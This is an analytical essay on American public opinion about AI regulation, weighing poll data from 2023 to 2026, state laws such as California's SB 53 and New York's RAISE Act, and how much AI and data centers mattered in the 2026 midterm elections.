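| Poll | Position | All | Republicans | Democrats |
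|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov/Economist, May 2023 | The government should regulate AI heavily or somewhat | 72% | 73% | 79% |
| Pew, August 2024 | More worried that the government will regulate AI too little than too much | 58% | 55% | 65% |
| University of Massachusetts Amherst, April 2025 | The government should strictly regulate AI | 58% | 54% | 66% |
| Quinnipiac, April 2025 | The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 57% | 83% |
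| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Supports a formal safety review for advanced AI models | 65% | 66% | 64% |

The questions differ, so the table can't show small changes in support. But it shows majorities in both parties every time, which makes Monmouth's 36% among Republicans look unusual. That figure's wide margin of error and the question's mention of a federal agency may both have contributed. The widest gap between the parties in the table, 26 points, comes from Quinnipiac's question, which invited people to judge the government while Trump was running it.

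The AI Policy Institute calls party differences "negligible" and says the widest in its 2026 poll was 11 points, on export controls, but its detailed results include wider gaps. Among Democrats, 76% supported a review process like the one for new drugs, compared with 64% of Republicans. When the alternative was no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans supported the temporary ban. These gaps are still modest by the standards of American politics.

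The large swings in opinion that Scherer thought possible have not happened, even though AI has become far more familiar since 2017. If anything, attitudes toward it have hardened. Marquette Law School (2026) reported in April that negative opinion of AI was high and that opposition to data centers was growing among all partisan groups. Scherer's other doubt, about how deep the support goes, is harder to dismiss, because people can hold the same opinion for nine years, and keep it after hearing the arguments against it, without caring enough to vote on it.

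## Whether public concern was what policy lacked

Stein-Perlman's conclusion is right if officials mainly lacked understanding and good proposals, but not if they could ignore the public because so few people would base their vote on AI. Some of his readers rejected the goal itself because they expected regulation to do more harm than good. Nearly four years of lawmaking and one national election now offer some evidence on each view.

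### Officials who wanted rules but felt unprepared

The best evidence for Stein-Perlman's argument comes from a survey of officials, which his post lacked. In *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked the same questions of 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. The share who favored regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. If both were simple random samples, the margin of error on that change would be about 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 18-point rise. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

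Yet only 30% of the officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not. We would expect this if Stein-Perlman was right. Explaining the technology to these officials, or giving them a well-drafted rule, would plausibly achieve more than giving them further evidence that their constituents were worried.

The survey is limited because local officials don't write state or federal law. Most of them (57%) thought they were unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years, so they had little reason to study it. Members of Congress have specialist staff and hold hearings, and their main difficulty may be different. The survey also provides some evidence for the opposing view, since the rise in support came in the year when ChatGPT made AI a common subject of conversation. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, but they expect support to jump again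 after future advances. If officials do respond to public attention, more of it would have been useful.

A second argument supports Stein-Perlman's view. Congress regularly passes laws on subjects that almost no voter would call important, such as pipeline safety, when members agree on a text and no powerful group objects. AI regulation could have passed this way too, in which case it lacked a text that members could agree on. Hatz and colleagues report that the number of AI-related bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, and they describe lack of consensus in Congress as the biggest obstacle to a comprehensive law. Introducing a bill takes little effort, but 181 of them suggest that Congress cared enough about AI to act "at all", which is the modest reading of the post.

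### Support that few people would vote on

The opposing view is that AI lacked salience as a political issue. Some of the evidence comes from Stein-Perlman himself, who wrote for AI Impacts in September 2023 that fewer than 1% of people called AI the most important political issue. He relied partly on Gallup's long-running question about the country's most important problem.

Such a low figure weakens the step from support to action. Suppose a congressional district has 300,000 voters and 70% of them favor an AI safety law, but only 0.5% choose their candidate based on AI. Then at most 1,500 votes depend on what the representative does. If an industry group can credibly threaten to run advertisements that would reduce the representative's share of the vote by 1%, or 3,000 votes, opposing the law is the safer choice, even though 210,000 voters favor it. This is the strongest argument against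 the post, because it holds even if every poll Stein-Perlman cited is accurate.

Still, people can vote on AI without calling it the top issue. Someone who ranks it fifth may punish a representative who seems careless about it. The Gallup figure shows that AI was not driving many votes in 2023, but a cautious politician might have paid attention to it anyway.

Advocacy groups tried to close this gap with polls. Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute to channel what Americans feel about AI and "pressure lawmakers to take action". In December 2023 the institute argued that politicians had an incentive to support slowing AI down because a strong majority of voters wanted it, but conceded that AI was less salient than other topics because its effects so far had been moderate. This weakens the argument, since a majority gives politicians an incentive only if some of its members will vote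 on the issue. The strategy makes more sense as an attempt to raise salience by repeatedly reminding journalists and lawmakers that politicians could lose votes over AI.

Colson also made an argument closer to Stein-Perlman's. In Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, an article about an Institute poll from January 2025, he said party leaders were free to go against their constituents but needed to know what they wanted. His argument implies that officials lacked information about public opinion that a poll could supply.

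In *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, made a more patient version of the argument, that the public often supports a policy years before politicians take it up. Its examples were marijuana legalization, term limits and universal health insurance. These are weak evidence that support will eventually be enough. Many states have legalized marijuana, but Congress has adopted neither term limits for its own members nor universal health insurance. The Center seems to have recognized this problem, since it added that turning opinion into political demands takes time and effort, which is close to saying that AI policy lacked salience.

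Congressional staff had apparently noticed no such demands even by spring 2026. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% named AI or data centers, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. If these advisers saw little electoral danger in AI, polls showing wide support for regulation probably didn't worry members of Congress much.

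### The objection that regulation would backfire

Several commenters on Stein-Perlman's post thought both of these views missed the point. One argued that regulation had done harm in most other fields and would probably do worse in AI, because few people in or out of government know anything about alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. The commenter described several ways in which rules could hamper that work:

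- They could drive researchers out of the field.
- They could require "alignment" procedures that don't work and get in the way of finding ones that do.
- They could push companies to train AI systems to say what is socially acceptable instead of what is true, which would make it harder to tell how the systems work.

The same commenter said that the state is "not aligned", meaning that governments don't reliably pursue the good of the people they govern. On this view, asking for political action without a plan to steer it is like building powerful AI without a plan for alignment. Public enthusiasm for regulation would then be a danger, and it would be better to help officials do nothing. The commenter's one exception was that regulation might be worth having if it slowed the development of more capable systems while leaving alignment research mostly alone.

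Stein-Perlman replied that the obvious answer was to fight bad regulation. He then said more seriously that he had not yet worked on how to improve regulation, had "just noticed a thing about public opinion", and thought some possible regulations would be good. The commenter answered that fighting bad regulation describes what a solution should do without providing one. That seems fair, but it weakens the post less than it might seem, because the post asked for a good government response and said the main challenge was helping officials act well. Someone who fears clumsy rules has a strong reason to agree, unless they think officials can't be helped to act well.

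The public had doubts about government too, as GovAI's 2018 survey had found. The Center for AI Policy cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Queensland in which 67% of Americans called AI regulation necessary but only 53% wanted the government and existing regulators to do it. Even so, in a 2023 Ipsos poll that AI Impacts reported, 75% thought unchecked development of AI was a bigger risk than government regulation slowing it down, and 21% thought the opposite. That question doesn't test the commenter's objection, which was mostly about badly designed rules and only partly about speed.

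### Which laws passed and which failed

State legislators introduced 191 AI-related bills in 2023 and enacted 14, according to Hatz and colleagues. Most of the new laws dealt with particular uses, such as deepfakes in political advertising. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety that October, but Donald Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025.

California is the most informative case. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models guard against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it applied to models based on their size and cost, without regard to how people would use them. He asked experts to recommend a better approach, and in September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety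 plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December.

This sequence favors Stein-Perlman because both laws passed while very few people called AI their top issue, and because in California a proposal that officials found better succeeded where an earlier one had failed. But the California law that passed was also much weaker. Someone who thinks salience was missing can reply that Newsom could veto the stronger bill because hardly any voters would hold it against him. The veto fits both explanations, and it is hard to say how much weight Newsom's stated reasons deserve. The commenter's worst fears have not come true in either state, since neither law tells developers which alignment methods to use, but laws this mild are not much of a test of that objection.

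Congress has not passed a comparable law. Much of the federal fight has been over whether to preempt state AI laws, and poll results on that question depend heavily on the wording. In May 2025 the House voted to block most state AI laws for ten years, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Supporters then failed to get a similar measure into that year's military spending bill. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Senate vote shows that lawmakers were willing to resist the industry on AI well before the issue mattered much in elections. But Republican governors and state attorneys general had also objected, and they had their own powers to defend, so the vote is only weak evidence that public concern was already enough.

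### How much AI mattered in the 2026 midterms

Polls around the elections of 3 November 2026 differed widely on how important AI was to voters. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Was this the AI election?* that fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers when *The New York Times* and Siena asked for the most important issue in deciding their vote. In an October poll by NBC News, 3% called AI data centers the country's most important issue. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, health care and the Iran war topped Gallup's ranking of election issues.

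Other questions produced far higher numbers. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Lange (2026) in *Factbox-Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections*, 42% of registered voters said limiting construction of AI data centers was very important or the most important issue. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that 56% in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

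These results are compatible because the questions measure different things. When people can name only one issue, AI competes with the cost of living, which 48% chose in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. When a pollster asks about data centers alone, people can call them a major factor and say the same of other issues. The exit poll therefore probably overstates how many votes the subject changed, and the 0.5% figure understates how many people had it in mind. Either way, AI was more salient than in 2023, when hardly anyone would have asked about data centers.

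AI probably did not decide many votes. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, a post-election analysis for Transformer, concluded that it did not seem to have done so outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* disagrees in part, attributing the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim's reading fits the polls better. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 48% of those voting thought of their ballot as a vote against Trump, which explains much of the Democratic landslide without AI.

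The losses of industry-funded campaign groups are also weaker evidence than they look. Leading the Future, a network funded by technology investors and OpenAI's president, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the network spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate there, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". But most Republicans supported by either the industry or groups that want stronger safeguards also lost, so party apparently mattered more than who paid for the advertisements. The industry's groups also spent less than their opponents. Gage puts their spending at $27.9 million, against $44.4 million for groups that favor AI safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds.

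The most expensive contest over AI was a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and a rival network, Public First, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Voters could reject Bores without rejecting safety rules, so the result is weak evidence of whether they wanted those rules.

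### Anger at data centers and support for safety rules

The clearest sign of salience was in local ballot measures, where voters went against the data center industry in 40 of 41. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters, including most Republicans, opposed having a data center built in their community. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long under Republican control.

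None of this shows that people will vote for safety rules. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), which is sympathetic to data centers, says voters worry mainly that data centers will raise electricity prices. A company could address that worry by building its own power plant or putting the data center in another state, and neither would make the AI models inside any safer. Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so Democrats had less of a contrast to draw. Candidates in harder races may also have been more likely to try the message.

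The ballot measures partly support the commenter who feared regulation, because they show strong public feeling leading to blunt restrictions that have little to do with safety. They might also fit the exception the commenter allowed. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data center capacity. If that slowed the development of more capable systems, alignment researchers would have more time but less computing power.

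Anger at data centers may still help safety rules by making politicians more willing to confront the industry. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, interprets the midterms as a vote for guardrails on AI. She has an interest in that interpretation, as a Democratic member of Congress and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a pending federal bill on the most capable models. Hashim expects Congress to pass something stronger in early 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. The Democrats could hold 56 Senate seats and would then need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Members also have less reason to fear the industry's money now, but Trump would still have to sign the bill.

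If Hashim is right, the salience view gains some support, since a rise in public anger will have come shortly before the first strong federal law. The support would be limited, because the Democrats owe their majority mostly to other issues. Agreeing on what to pass may be harder, since, as Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, many different kinds of Democrats won and they have little consensus on AI. The new Congress will have more public concern behind it than any before, but it will still have to settle on a good law, which Stein-Perlman considered the main problem in 2023.
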